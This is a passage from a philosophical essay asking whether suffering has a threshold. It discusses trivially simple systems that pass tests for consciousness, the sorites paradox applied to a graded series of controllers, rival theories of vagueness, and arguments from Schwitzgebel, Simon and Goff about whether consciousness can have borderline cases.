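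On a simple reading of the theory, a broadcast reward far below average would be a conscious pain. The robot is also harder to exclude than the learning thermostat, because it stops working if it runs out of energy and can therefore register a threat to itself. Yet it needs little more than three subtractions, a comparison and a log file. Tomasik thinks the robot is marginally sentient, much less so than a human. He notes that people who feel some sympathy for it might no longer do so if the same program ran in a virtual world with no screen.

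Tomasik compares such cases with Campbell's law, a principle from social science which holds that the more people rely on a numerical indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to distort it, as when schools judged by test scores teach to the test. Once someone proposes a simple test for sentience, a programmer can write a program that does little besides pass it. For example, researchers test animals for self-awareness by putting a spot of dye on their faces and watching how they behave at a mirror. An engineer could train a robot to recognize the dye on its own image and touch its face.

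The comparison suggests that a criterion can be good evidence in one setting and poor evidence in another. Nobody designed chimpanzees to pass the mirror test, so a chimpanzee that passes probably has other abilities that usually accompany self-recognition. The robot passes because its maker designed it to. If a threshold is only a rough guide to which animals suffer, an exception that someone built on purpose does little to undermine it. The exception matters more if passing the threshold is supposed to be part of what makes a state suffering.

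Trivial instances also occur in systems that nobody designed. *The search for invertebrate consciousness* (Birch, 2020) discusses learned avoidance, which in people often involves an unpleasant experience. Researchers have found it in *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm one millimetre long with 302 neurons, and in rat spinal cords disconnected from the brain. Birch thinks it would be credulous to infer consciousness from the behaviour alone, though he does not rule it out in either case.

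Tomasik's remedy is to use several measures. If a robot passed many variations of the mirror test and a wide range of other physical and mental tests, using general methods resembling those of a brain, he would consider it very likely to be conscious to a significant degree. Passing fewer tests, or passing them with cruder methods, would make it "less conscious". Using many tests makes cheating much harder, but it does not produce a cutoff, because someone would still have to decide how many tests are enough and how general the methods must be.

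### Precise theories and vague ones

Doerig and colleagues, who include Herzog, later made the small network argument one of four tests that they applied to 13 theories of consciousness. They also ask whether a theory explains the contrast between conscious and unconscious processing. In visual masking, for example, an image can become invisible when another quickly follows it, although it still influences what people do. A theory should explain what differs between trials when people see the image and trials when they don't.

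Another test is the unfolding argument. For any network with loops, an engineer could in principle build one without loops that gives the same responses to the same inputs. If consciousness depended on the loops, no experiment based on responses could show it. This is a problem for thresholds based on recurrence or integrated information. It is less of a problem for a functional account that includes a state's relations to other internal states, because the two networks could differ in those relations even if they behaved identically.

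The remaining test, the "other systems" argument, is whether we can use a theory to work out what else is conscious. For instance, one theory locates consciousness in loops between the thalamus and the cortex. Damage to this system can put a person into a coma, but that does not settle whether an animal without a thalamus could be conscious by other means. To find out, we would need to know what the loops do that matters for consciousness.

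Passing one of these tests makes it harder to pass the other. If a theorist describes the crucial mechanism precisely enough to recognize it in other systems, somebody can usually build it out of a few neurons. If the description is vague, the small network no longer clearly qualifies, but nobody can tell whether an octopus or a robot has the mechanism. Higher-order thought theory has both problems. If a higher-order thought is any second stage of processing that represents the first, very simple programs are conscious. If it is a thought in the everyday sense, we need to know what counts as a thought in nonhumans.

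Attention schema theory is the most relevant case for illusionists. Like Frankish's account, it traces the apparent inner quality of experience to a simplified model that the brain keeps of itself, in this case of its own attention. Doerig and colleagues think such a model plausibly requires a reasonable level of complexity, because it has to represent what attention is as well as where it points. But a small network might be enough if modelling attention only meant keeping a map of where the system is processing information more intensively. An illusionist who sets a threshold of self-modelling therefore has to say how detailed the model must be and what it must represent.

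A theorist could also accept that the small networks are conscious. Doerig and colleagues object that this leaves the lower limit of consciousness without evidence, since experimenters cannot compare conscious and unconscious states in a two-neuron network as they can in a person. They also raise what they call the large network argument, that if fewer than ten neurons can be conscious, a human brain may contain billions of conscious subsystems. If the same were true of suffering, a person with a toothache might contain a vast number of sufferers.

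Defenders of particular theories have replied that their theories require more than these examples assume. Michel and Lau, in *Higher-order theories do just fine*, defend perceptual reality monitoring, a theory on which the brain has to judge whether its sensory activity reflects the outside world. The mechanism must distinguish activity the brain generates itself from activity caused by outside stimuli, and meaningful signals from noise. Most importantly, it must pass its results to a general system for forming beliefs and making rational decisions. They add that on the higher-order thought theory, the second stage must be able to represent concepts. They doubt that small networks can do any of this.

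This reply seems to depend mostly on the requirement of a general reasoning system. A microphone that subtracts the noise of the robot carrying it makes a crude distinction between self-produced and external signals, and many simple filters separate signals from noise. General reasoning is much harder to build, but it also comes in degrees, since a system can reason about more or fewer subjects and combine more or fewer beliefs. Michel and Lau ask whether simple networks might perform the functions in several rival theories "at least to some degree", and a critic can ask the same about their theory.

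They allow that a machine with the right mechanism could be conscious in principle, but they suspect that running that mechanism in real time might require hardware so similar to a nervous system that it would essentially be biological. If so, there might be far fewer possible intermediate systems than the smooth series suggests. This limit on what engineers can build would not show how much reality monitoring or reasoning is enough.

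In *Response to commentaries on 'hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness'*, Doerig and colleagues reported a consensus that theories should explain the difference between conscious and unconscious processing, but their other criteria remained controversial. One objection is that a scientific theory may describe a mechanism instead of a function, so two systems that behave alike need not be equally conscious. A defender of a functional account of suffering can use this objection only if the difference in mechanism is also a difference in what the internal states do.

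### How much of the human mechanism is necessary?

Even if researchers proved that global workspace theory is correct for healthy adult humans, they would still have to decide how much of the human workspace another system needs to be conscious. In people, the workspace broadcasts information to systems for speech, planning, reasoning and understanding other minds, among others. Birch asks how many of these systems one could remove and still have consciousness. If any broadcast network is enough, very simple robots are conscious. But there is no reason to require the full human set, including language and moral reasoning. To learn which systems are unnecessary, researchers would need to know which animals and brain-damaged people are conscious, which they were supposed to work out from the theory.

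Shevlin (2021) calls this difficulty the specificity problem in *Non‐human consciousness and the specificity problem*. Non-human systems are unlikely to share the exact human architecture, so anyone applying a theory to them must decide how specifically to describe the mechanism. A fully detailed description fits only human beings, while "information sharing" also fits the three-sensor robot. Shevlin's earlier argument about trivial realizations concerned descriptions that are too general. The specificity problem adds that the human evidence may fit several levels of description equally well.

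Birch calls a related problem the dilemma of demandingness. A complete human workspace is very good evidence of consciousness, because people who have one can report what they experience, but no other animal has one. A less demanding condition would apply to more animals but have less evidence behind it.

His example of a less demanding condition is Björn Merker's theory that certain structures in the midbrain are enough for consciousness. Insects have brain regions that seem to do a similar job, so the theory would support consciousness in insects. Merker relies heavily on carers' reports that children born with severe damage to the cortex recognize people and respond with emotion. But these children have varying amounts of cortex left, and they cannot report whether they feel anything. Evidence against the theory comes from blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex guess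 correctly about objects in part of their visual field while reporting that they see nothing there. Their midbrains are intact, so if their reports are accurate, the midbrain alone does not produce conscious vision.

The dilemma is about evidence, so a definite minimum could still exist. It would be hard to find, because the best evidence comes from people who can describe their experiences, and a minimum that excluded only thermostats would be far below human complexity. The same limitation applies to suffering. Even if researchers knew exactly which functions distinguish severe pain from unconscious injury responses in adults, they would not know which of those functions a fish could lack and still suffer.

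One way to avoid the dilemma is to stop looking for a sufficient condition and treat similarity to the human mechanism as evidence. A complete human-like workspace might then justify near certainty, a workspace without speech somewhat less confidence, and information sharing alone very little. This is a reasonable way to compare a dog with a thermostat. But a 2% probability that a robot suffers does not mean that it suffers at 2% of human intensity, and it does not determine where suffering begins. The probabilities would also depend on how much one trusts the theory, even in the human case.

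Birch prefers a weaker assumption, that perceiving a stimulus consciously rather than unconsciously makes it easier to use a group of mental abilities on it. Researchers can look for these abilities in animals and test whether masking the stimulus removes them together. Shevlin defends a modified version of this approach. If masking disrupted the same abilities in bees as in people, that would be evidence that bees perceive some things consciously, but it would not settle how many of those abilities a simpler animal would need.

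## Does the lack of a sharp line make every cutoff arbitrary?

Suppose researchers agreed on which mechanism matters for suffering and could rank systems by how much of it they have. A critic could still ask why the line falls between one pair of neighbours and not the next. Imagine a series of 1,001 controllers, numbered c0 to c1000, each with very slightly more of the relevant mechanism than the one before. c0 is the thermostat that only switches a heater on and off. c1000 is a machine whose internal states do everything that those of a dog with a broken leg do, so on a functional account it suffers if the dog does. Nobody knows how to build most of these controllers, but numbering them makes the reasoning easier to check.

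### One premise, two conclusions

The critic's question is a version of the sorites paradox, which takes its name from the Greek word for a heap. Philosophers usually credit it to Eubulides, who lived in the fourth century BC. For the controllers, it runs like this:

1. c0 does not suffer.
2. For every n from 0 to 999, if cₙ does not suffer, then cₙ₊₁ does not suffer.
3. So c1000 does not suffer.

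The second premise is plausible because neighbouring systems differ so little, but anyone who applies it a thousand times has to conclude that a machine with all the inner workings of an injured dog does not suffer.

The argument also runs downwards. "If cₙ does not suffer, then cₙ₊₁ does not suffer" is equivalent to "if cₙ₊₁ suffers, then cₙ suffers", so the same premise gives:

1. c1000 suffers.
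2. For every n from 0 to 999, if cₙ₊₁ suffers, then cₙ suffers.
3. So c0 suffers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) points out that these arguments come in pairs, and that accepting both leads to contradiction. In this case, every controller would both suffer and not suffer. The small-step premise alone gives no reason to prefer the downward argument, which would trivialize suffering by extending it to every controller, because the premise equally supports the conclusion that nothing in the series suffers.

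If we had to give up either "the dog suffers" or "c0 does not suffer", a critic might reasonably give up the second, because we are much surer about the dog than about the thermostat. However, we can keep both by rejecting the small-step premise. Almost everyone rejects the same kind of premise about baldness. A man with no hairs on his head is bald, and one more hair never seems to make the difference, yet a man with a million hairs is not bald. Peter Unger and Samuel Wheeler are exceptions who conclude that there are no heaps and that nobody is bald, and the corresponding view of pain would be that nobody has ever suffered.

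The critic therefore needs a reason to trust the premise more for "suffers" than for "bald". One possible reason is that consciousness cannot have borderline cases. However, Perkins, in *Vagueness and the Philosophy of Perception*, finds good initial reason to think it can.

### What is wrong with the small-step premise?

Rejecting the premise seems to require accepting a sharp line. If c0 does not suffer and c1000 does, some controller must be the first that does. Theories of vagueness differ mainly over how to respond to this argument.

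Epistemicists hold that there is a sharp line but that we cannot know where it is. Timothy Williamson, who defends this view, holds that there is one grain whose removal turns a heap into a non-heap. Similarly, c437 might be the first controller that suffers, in which case the small-step premise fails only at the step from c436 to c437. Crispin Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, notes that epistemicists must give reasons to believe in such cutoffs and explain why nobody can find them.

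Williamson answers that the boundary depends on all the ways people are disposed to use a word, and nobody can survey them all. Someone who judged that c437 suffers would be right, but only by luck. If people had used the word slightly differently, the line might have fallen at c440, and she would still have made the same judgement. To know that a controller suffers, she needs a margin for error, so the controllers just below it must suffer too. With a margin of 20 steps, nobody could know of any controller below c457 that it suffers.

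The main problem with epistemicism is that nobody can say how usage sets the cutoff at c437 rather than c438. Speakers might be as reluctant to say that a controller suffers as to say that it does not. Williamson replies that a statement is false unless something makes it true, so a tie in usage makes it false. This is harmless for heaps, but for suffering it would mean that a controller does not suffer because speakers are evenly divided about it, which seems a strange way to settle a moral question.

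Supervaluationists think the meaning of "suffers" is incomplete. Kit Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, proposes that a vague sentence is true if it is true on every admissible way of making its words completely precise, and false if it is false on every one. Suppose "suffers" has 401 admissible sharpenings, one placing the first sufferer at each position from c300 to c700. Then "c200 suffers" is false and "c800 suffers" is true, because all the sharpenings agree on them. "c500 suffers" is true on the 201 sharpenings that put the cutoff at c500 or lower and false on the other 200, so it is neither true nor false.

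"Some controller is the first that suffers" is true on all 401 sharpenings, but the first sufferer is different on each, so "c437 is the first that suffers" is true on only one. The small-step premise is false as a claim about every step, because each sharpening has a step where it fails. It is still tempting because no single step is false on every sharpening. Of the thousand steps, 599 hold on all the sharpenings, and each of the other 401 fails on just one.

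Fine uses this to answer the natural defence that if the premise is not true, it must be false, in which case there is an exact cutoff and the word was precise all along. He thinks neither step follows, because a sentence can fail to be true without being false, and a cutoff can exist on every sharpening without there being any particular place where it lies.

One drawback is that a statement that something exists can be true when no instance of it is. Similarly, "either c500 suffers or it does not" is true, although neither half is. Fine defends this by comparing vagueness with ambiguity. If John has gone fishing on a river bank, "John went to the bank" is true on one meaning of "bank" and false on the other, but "either John went to the bank or he did not" is true on both. The range from 300 to 700 is also suspiciously exact. If one small step can't turn a non-sufferer into a sufferer,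 it is hard to see how one could turn a clear non-sufferer into a borderline case. Fine later proposed a different approach to vagueness.

In a degree theory, a sentence can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. Suppose "cₙ suffers" is completely false up to c300, then becomes truer by 1/400 at each step until it is completely true from c700 onward. Then "c400 suffers" is 0.25 true and "c500 suffers" is 0.5 true. These are degrees of truth, so they do not mean that c500 suffers half as intensely as c1000.

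On the usual rule, an "if" statement falls short of complete truth by the amount of truth lost from its first part to its second. Going up the series, the truth of "cₙ does not suffer" falls by 1/400 at each step between c300 and c700, so the "if" statement for each of those 400 steps is 0.9975 true, and the other 600 are completely true. The loss over ten borderline steps is only 0.025, which is easy to overlook. But the loss over all 400 is 1, so "cₙ does not suffer" goes from completely true at c300 to completely false at c700.

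Combining borderline statements causes difficulty for a degree theory. The usual rule gives a statement with "and" the lower of the degrees of its two parts. If "c400 suffers" is 0.25 true and "c500 suffers" is 0.5 true, then "c400 suffers and c500 does not" is 0.25 true, although c500 has more of the relevant mechanism and the statement is false on every sharpening. In an essay about heaps, Williamson (2016) objects that a degree theory goes wrong even about exact duplicates. If two copies of c500 stand side by side, "the right one suffers and the left one does not" is half true, although there is no difference between them. Even "c500 suffers or does not suffer" is only half true, as Williamson also notes for heaps.

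Changing the rule for "and" does not solve this problem. Fine imagines a blob on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink and the blob is pink" ought to be as true as "the blob is pink", whereas "the blob is pink and red" ought to be false. If "pink" and "red" are each half true of the blob, no rule that uses only the parts' degrees of truth can give both results. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington avoids the problem with a degree theory that has no such rule. But anyone who takes the numbers seriously still has to justify calling "c500 suffers" 0.5 true rather than 0.45.

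Contextualists look instead at how the standard for using a word shifts. Suppose someone goes up the series, judging each controller in turn, and first says "suffers" at c430. On Diana Raffman's early account, when the person switches, they also become inclined to say it of c429 and several earlier controllers, despite having just said the opposite. The person therefore never judges two neighbours differently while considering them together. The small-step premise seems true because people easily confuse it with this fact about pairs.

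Critics complained that this explains how speakers behave but doesn't address the original series. The complaint is especially pressing for suffering, because a change of standard can alter which controllers the word "suffers" covers without changing anything inside c500. A shopper can set the standard for "large apple" to suit a recipe, but it would be more troubling if the owner of c500 could set the standard for "suffers" to save money on electricity.

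### Is the hidden line avoidable?

Many people reject epistemicism because they cannot believe that "tall" has an exact boundary that nobody could ever find. MacFarlane (2019) argues in *How to Resist Epistemicism* that supervaluationists and degree theorists have hidden boundaries too. If some sentences are neither true nor false, there is an unknowable line where "does not suffer" stops being true. If truth comes in degrees, there is an unknowable line where the degree of truth of "does not suffer" first drops below 1. In the example these lines lie at about c300, and nobody could say why they should not lie at c301.

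MacFarlane rejects all such lines because speakers normally intend their hearers to recognize what they mean, and a threshold that neither can know can play no part in this. He imagines a group of apples between 52 and 92 millimetres across. Someone can ask for "the large apple", meaning the 92-millimetre one, or for "a few of the large apples", without misusing the word in either case. The people in a conversation share a set of constraints, for example that the 85-millimetre apple counts as large and the 80-millimetre one does not. On his view, there is no further fact about where between those two sizes the threshold lies.

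If this is right about "suffers", a discussion could settle that mice count and thermostats do not, and there would be no undiscovered fact about exactly where the cutoff lies. But a shopper who counts only one apple as large and a shopper who counts four may simply have different purposes, while people who disagree about whether a mouse suffers usually think they disagree about what the mouse feels.

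### Three complaints about a cutoff

Calling a cutoff arbitrary can mean that another placement would have been equally correct, that nobody can know the correct placement, or that there is no reason to treat cases just either side of it differently. These complaints are independent. A country that drives on the left could just as well have chosen the right, but everyone there knows the rule and has a good reason to follow it. Nobody will ever know whether Cicero had an odd or even number of coins in his purse when he died, but only one answer is correct.

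| Theory | Would another cutoff be equally correct? | Is there a correct cutoff that nobody can know? | Does the theory supply a reason to treat neighbours differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | No | Yes | Only that "suffers" is true of one and false of the other |
| Supervaluationism | Yes, anywhere from 300 to 700 | No, though the edges of the range may be unknowable | No |
| Degrees of truth | No sharp cutoff is completely correct | No, though the points where truth reaches 0 and 1 may be unknowable | At most a difference of 1/400 |
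| Contextualism | Yes, by a different standard | On most versions, no | Only the purposes of the speakers |

Having several equally correct cutoffs is less of a problem than it sounds. In her later work, Raffman argues that a word is vague because there are several permissible places to stop applying it. In a series of ballerinas aged from 60 down to 20, a competent speaker could stop calling them old at 33, 32 or 31½. Each choice is arbitrary, but none is a mistake. Wright makes a related point about colour in *On the Characterisation of Borderline Cases*. Calling a patch between red and orange "red" doesn't show that someone has bad eyesight or misunderstands the word, and neither does calling it "orange".

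Two people who knew everything about c500 might therefore disagree about whether it suffers without either being confused. Wright leaves open whether one of them could know that she was right. Someone who defends a threshold can accept this, as long as she doesn't insist that the minimum lies exactly at c437. She would claim that suffering requires enough of the mechanism, and that "enough" is vague.

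The complaint about knowledge is weaker still, because there can be a fact that nobody is able to discover. Our ignorance may also have little to do with vagueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness distinguishes absolute borderline cases from relative ones. A relative case has a definite answer that we lack the means to find. In an absolute case the question itself is unsettled because, as Charles Sanders Peirce put it in 1902, "the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate". Much of our uncertainty about worms and insects could be of the relative kind, in which case a better theory of pain would reduce it. Vagueness would be the likely explanation only if the uncertainty remained when we knew everything about how the animal worked.

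None of these theories fully answers the remaining complaint, that there is no good reason to treat neighbours differently. Suppose the epistemicist is right that c437 is the first controller that suffers. Then it may be wrong to leave c437 in its bad state and harmless to leave c436 in an almost identical one. The epistemicist can reply that c437 suffers and c436 does not, which is the best possible reason to treat them differently. But on Williamson's account, slightly different habits of speech would have put the boundary at c440 without changing either machine. It is hard to believe that an accident of vocabulary could fully explain why one machine's state matters and the other's does not.

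Supervaluationists have no pair of neighbours to defend, since on their view there is no particular step where suffering truly begins. They can agree with the critic that nothing justifies treating c436 and c437 differently. A degree theorist can point to a difference of 1/400 between the two, which seems to justify at most a very small difference in treatment.

Fine thinks the apparent arbitrariness of a cutoff has nothing to do with vagueness as such. If a camel can carry some number of straws, it seems that it should be able to carry one more, and yet some straw breaks its back. This happens at a definite point, with no vague words involved. The example helps the defender of a threshold, because small steps can evidently lead to a large result. It also shows what a reason for treating neighbours differently would look like. Before the last straw the camel is standing and afterwards it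 is lying on the ground, and anyone can see why that matters. The system that became unstable at a gain of 8 was like this too. If something comparable happened between c436 and c437, the critic's complaint would lose most of its force. Vagueness supplies nothing comparable. (Someone may also hold that a small difference can have large moral effects without any visible collapse, but that is a further claim about morality.)

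People often draw a line simply because they need one. Bernard Williams (1995), in *Which slopes are slippery?*, discusses limits on how long scientists may experiment on human embryos, and separates two objections. According to the "horrible result" argument, the permitted period will grow until it includes experiments on developed embryos. According to the "arbitrary result" argument, the problem is that there is a slope at all. A lawmaker can answer the second by saying that any time limit needs a last day, and that the reason for having one need not be a reason for choosing that particular day. An official who had to decide which machines to inspect could give the same answer, but it would not establish that the machines just below the line do not suffer, as a threshold view is supposed to do.

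### From no sharp line to no difference

The lack of a sharp line between a thermostat and a dog does not show that they have the same capacity for suffering. Critics sometimes go further and argue that it does, a mistake philosophers call the continuum fallacy. They assume that if each thing in a series is nearly the same as the next, the first must be nearly the same as the last. A child grows too little in a day for anyone to notice, but a ten-year-old is more than half a metre taller than a newborn.

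In a weaker form of the fallacy, the critic grants that the ends differ but concludes that all cutoffs between them are equally good. If the admissible cutoffs run from c300 to c700, putting the first sufferer at c12 would count c12 to c299 as sufferers, although they clearly don't suffer. Putting it at c950 would leave out 250 clear sufferers, from c700 to c949. Of the thousand places where a line could separate c0 from c1000, 599 are wrong on every sharpening, and an epistemicist would reject all but one. So even if the choice between c436 and c437 is arbitrary, it doesn't follow that every cutoff is.

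The critic can still challenge how the series was set up without committing the fallacy. The upward argument started from the premise that c0 does not suffer, and the admissible range depends on the assumption that c299 does not suffer either. Both assumptions are at issue in the trivialization problem. Tomasik, who allows that even a thermostat might have a trace of consciousness, would not accept that the series contains any clear non-sufferers. A theory of vagueness describes the cases between the clear ones, but it does not establish which cases are clear. A defender who wants to exclude the thermostat therefore needs a separate argument that c0 does not suffer.

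The critic can also object that the controllers formed a single ranking only because we supposed researchers had agreed on one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that redness depends on hue, brightness and saturation, and that there may be no answer to which of two reddish patches is redder. If suffering depends on both memory and the desire for relief, the same could be true of two machines when one has more memory and the other has a stronger desire for relief.

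A vague cutoff also doesn't show that the dimension matters morally. Helmut could admit that greenish eyes are borderline cases of "brown" and answer the sorites argument in both directions, but he would still have no reason to disregard the welfare of people with brown eyes.

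## Could suffering begin at a sharp line?

A natural break in the series would answer the critic of thresholds better than any theory of vagueness. If one of the controllers between c0 and c1000 were the first to have an entirely new kind of state, we would have a reason to treat it differently from the one before it, just as we have a reason to treat a camel differently once the last straw has broken its back. The hidden line that epistemicists believe in is not this kind of break, because they think "bald" and "heap" have hidden lines too.

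In *Borderline consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2023) concludes that consciousness is more like being green than like an electron's being in the lowest orbital of a hydrogen atom. Turquoise is neither clearly green nor clearly not green, whereas the electron is either in that orbital or not, if we ignore quantum superpositions. Most people think that an unconscious thing cannot suffer, so on their view, if consciousness began at a sharp line, nothing below that line would suffer.

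Suffering might still begin gradually somewhere above the line. Simon (2016), in *Vagueness and zombies*, argues that consciousness has no borderline cases, but allows that it can be vague whether an experience is a pain or a tickle. The first conscious controller might have only neutral experiences, and the capacity for unpleasant ones might emerge little by little in later controllers. So even if Simon is right, the placement question about suffering remains open, except that suffering can't begin below the line.

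### Four options

Schwitzgebel starts with four possibilities: nothing is conscious, everything is conscious, a sharp line separates conscious systems from the rest, or some systems are borderline cases. In a borderline case, it is neither determinately true nor determinately false that the system has any experience. Someone who wakes up disoriented is not a borderline case, because she is definitely having an experience, though a confused one.

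Panpsychism, the view that everything is conscious, may still need to draw a line between combinations of particles that are conscious and combinations that aren't. Even if a single electron is conscious, a pair of electrons may not be a further conscious thing. If every combination counts, however scattered, each particle in a person's body belongs to something like 10^(10^79) conscious systems. A panpsychist who finds this excessive has to say which combinations count, and must then choose between a sharp line and borderline cases. Someone who thinks nothing is conscious has a similar problem, because a waking person still differs from a stone in some way, and that difference could be sharp or vague.

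Schwitzgebel expects borderline cases mainly because most scientific theories base consciousness on something that comes in degrees. Workspace theories base it on how widely a brain shares information, and even jellyfish and snails use nerve signals to coordinate whole-body movements. Other theories base it on how flexibly an animal learns, or how long it retains a trace of one event while waiting for the next. On any of these theories, a system is conscious if it has enough of the relevant property, and the theories give no reason to think that the threshold is exact.

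### A sudden change

Consciousness might appear suddenly once a brain's workspace reaches a certain size, much as water cools for a long time before it freezes, or a wooden beam bends a little more under each added weight before it snaps. Schwitzgebel points out that even these changes take time, and that a close enough look would reveal intermediate stages. If consciousness must be either present or absent at every instant, its boundary has to be sharper than that of any ordinary brain process it could depend on.

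Schwitzgebel then poses a dilemma. If consciousness began the way water freezes, with many properties changing together, then memory, attention, behaviour and brain activity ought to change abruptly at the same moment. Much does change quickly when a sleeper wakes, but people report dreams from both REM and non-REM sleep, so consciousness does not start at waking. Some patients are apparently conscious under general anaesthesia, and the brain networks involved do not always change together. He also sees no moment in the development of a foetus or infant when everything changes at once, and no gap between animals that have the usual signs of consciousness and animals that lack them.

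A defender of a sharp line can answer that consciousness switches on suddenly while everything else changes gradually. Schwitzgebel thinks the consequences of this view are too hard to accept. Consciousness would appear without an equally sudden change in the information sharing, or whatever else was supposed to explain it. Scientists could not detect its arrival, because their methods rely on what people report and how their brains respond. Its arrival would also make hardly any difference to what anyone thought or did.

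Naming an exact workspace size does not by itself make the threshold non-arbitrary. There could be a thousand properties, each beginning at a slightly larger size than the one before, and only one of them might be consciousness. If nothing important happens at the size where consciousness begins, there is no reason to care about it more than about the properties that begin at nearby sizes.

The dilemma leaves out the possibility that a single important function might change abruptly while almost everything else stays the same. This happened with integral control in the heating series, where even a tiny gain let the controller reach its target. If suffering depended on such an ability, it could begin at a sharp line with few outward signs. But the jump disappeared if the controller's memory leaked, and no leading theory of consciousness is based on a function that clearly changes abruptly.

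### The smallest possible experience

Alternatively, the first conscious creature might have had so little consciousness that nothing else needed to change much. Schwitzgebel calls this the "luminous penny" view and compares consciousness to money. A person with one penny can buy hardly more than a person with nothing, but definitely has some money. Similarly, a sea anemone might feel only a faint urge to withdraw from something noxious, and that would be enough to make it conscious. Simon's position allows for something like this, since he accepts that experience can be more or less intense but thinks that any amount makes a creature conscious.

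It is hard to find a creature with only the smallest possible amount of consciousness. A lizard has complex vision, so if it sees anything consciously, it presumably sees more than a tiny grey dot. If it is conscious without seeing consciously, it is hard to say what its experience could consist of. The same reasoning applies to ants and snails, which also sense a good deal, and Schwitzgebel notes that Chalmers extended it to the thermostat. Defenders of a sharp line must therefore either accept something close to panpsychism or believe that some animal senses a great deal but experiences only a single dot. Higher-order theories face a similar problem, because the first conscious animal would need exactly one thought about itself, with a content as simple as "I exist".

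This argument is weak where it infers rich experience from rich senses. People with blindsight, and people looking at masked images, process much that they apparently do not consciously see. A lizard might likewise process a whole scene and experience only a trace of it. Schwitzgebel calls such a view odd, but he also holds that something contrary to common sense must be true in this field, so the view's oddness counts only modestly against it.

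The argument is weaker still when applied to suffering, because slight suffering does not require a simple mind. People with rich experiences often have very mild discomforts, such as a label scratching the back of the neck. The first creature to suffer might have had good eyesight, a reliable memory and an occasional faint unease, so it need not have been one of the simplest animals. But mild discomfort doesn't give suffering a sharp beginning either, because a scratchy label can be so slightly unpleasant that there seems to be no answer to whether it bothers the wearer or the wearer merely notices it.

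### Imagining a borderline experience

Many philosophers believe in a sharp line because they cannot imagine a borderline experience. Suppose someone asks what it is like to be a snail that is neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious. Any answer would describe an experience, which would make the snail conscious. If there is no answer, the snail seems to feel nothing.

Michael Antony developed this thought into an argument about concepts in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008). He sets out four conditions necessary for conceiving of borderline cases, and argues that "conscious state" fails some of them. On Schwitzgebel's reading, the argument depends on the idea that we need something to vary when we imagine a borderline case. We can picture a row of men, each with slightly less hair than the one before, but consciousness gives us nothing comparable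 to vary. We can't use a point of view, because anything that has one is already conscious. We can't use the number of neurons either, because people who think neurons have nothing to do with consciousness still share the concept. Antony had argued earlier, in *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2006), that if the concept is both sharp and correct, common versions of functionalism are false.

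Simon's argument is more explicit:

1. For every borderline case of a term, there is a description that shows a fully competent speaker why the case is borderline. "Five foot ten" does this for "tall" in a room of ordinary European men.
2. Zombies, which are physical duplicates of people but have no experience, are conceivable. So no physical or functional description implies, just by the meanings of the words, that anything is conscious.
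3. If a physical description showed that a creature was borderline conscious, a competent speaker could infer that the creature was not definitely a zombie, which contradicts step 2.
4. Descriptions in terms of experience do not show that a case is borderline either.
5. So "conscious" has no borderline cases.

Simon supports step 4 by going through possible borderline cases. Someone listening to a sound that grows steadily quieter may reach a point where she cannot tell whether she still hears it, but there could still be an exact moment when she stopped hearing it. If it were vague whether a creature felt pain or nothing, that would be a borderline case, but describing a state on the border between the two is as hard as the original task. Simon admits he has no general proof of step 4. He also makes an exception for the possibility that physical things have an inner nature that physics leaves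 out, since concepts of that nature might one day reveal borderline cases.

Schwitzgebel replies that the demand to imagine a borderline experience is paradoxical, because we would have to imagine definitely what it was like to be in a state that is not definitely like anything. He compares making this demand to looking through a filter that shows only people who are definitely bald and concluding that nobody is borderline bald. We can still understand the idea abstractly, as we understand the square root of −1 without being able to picture 3i sheep.

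He can therefore accept that our grasp of consciousness is incomplete without accepting that consciousness is sharp. He suggests that people in 1500 might have thought that metals could be gold to a greater or lesser degree, and that everything was either alive or not. Being gold turned out to be closer to all-or-nothing, and being alive closer to a matter of degree, but their words still picked out gold and living things. This reply seems right as far as it goes. Simon's first step concerns what a speaker with full mastery of a word could recognize, and it is hard to see why the boundaries of a natural phenomenon should depend on that.

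A reader of Schwitzgebel's blog post *On the Apparent Inconceivability of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021) also objected that one definitely bald man can be closer to the borderline than another, but it is harder to think of two conscious states that differ in this way. Schwitzgebel later answered that some vague terms don't work like "bald". Cars, lorries and bicycles all seem to be equally clear cases of vehicles, although a piece of cardboard used as a sled is a borderline one. He also suggests that less vivid or less widely broadcast experiences might be closer to the border, but he prefers not to rely on this.

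Another reader remembered hearing the surgeon and the anaesthetist talk during eye surgery under local anaesthetic, but only in patches and without taking in what they were saying. Schwitzgebel answered that even a little definite experience is enough for definite consciousness, so at most some moments among the patches might have been borderline. His answer is consistent, but it makes convincing examples of borderline consciousness almost impossible to find, because anything a person remembers clearly enough to report will count as a definite experience.

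In *Is Consciousness Vague?*, Geoffrey Hall defends borderline cases of consciousness by arguing that if it is vague whether a state was an experience, it can also be vague whether anyone knew about it. People would then have no clear examples to offer even if borderline states were common, so the lack of examples would not be evidence for or against borderline consciousness.

The common use of the phrase "something it is like" to talk about consciousness may also make consciousness seem sharper than it is. Schwitzgebel sums up the intuition he opposes as "A half-something is already a something", which assumes that there is either something or nothing it is like to be in a state. Perkins imagines a patient who is about to be sedated until he is completely unconscious and asks his doctor what that is like. She correctly answers that it is like being in a dreamless sleep. There is therefore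 something it is like, but the patient will have no experience. Perkins concludes that the phrase expresses similarity and is a poor guide to consciousness. However, people can express the same intuition without the phrase, such as by saying that a light is either on or off.

### From sharpness to panpsychism

*What Is Acquaintance with Consciousness?* outlines the philosopher Philip Goff's argument that property dualists must accept that consciousness is sharp. Property dualists think experience is a real feature of the world in addition to its physical features, and their arguments for this view commit them to the claim that our concept of consciousness reveals what consciousness is. On the linguistic theory of vagueness, a vague word is one that could be made precise in several ways. Goff reasons that people with such a concept could work out all these ways just by thinking, and he infers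 that it is never vague whether something is conscious.

Common sense holds that some large objects are conscious and others are not. If this is right and consciousness has no borderline cases, the laws connecting matter with experience must be so exact that a slight change to one fundamental particle could switch a creature's consciousness on or off. Goff (2014), in *Orthodox property dualism+the linguistic theory of vagueness=panpsychism*, finds this deeply implausible and concludes that orthodox property dualists who deny borderline cases should regard every large object as conscious.

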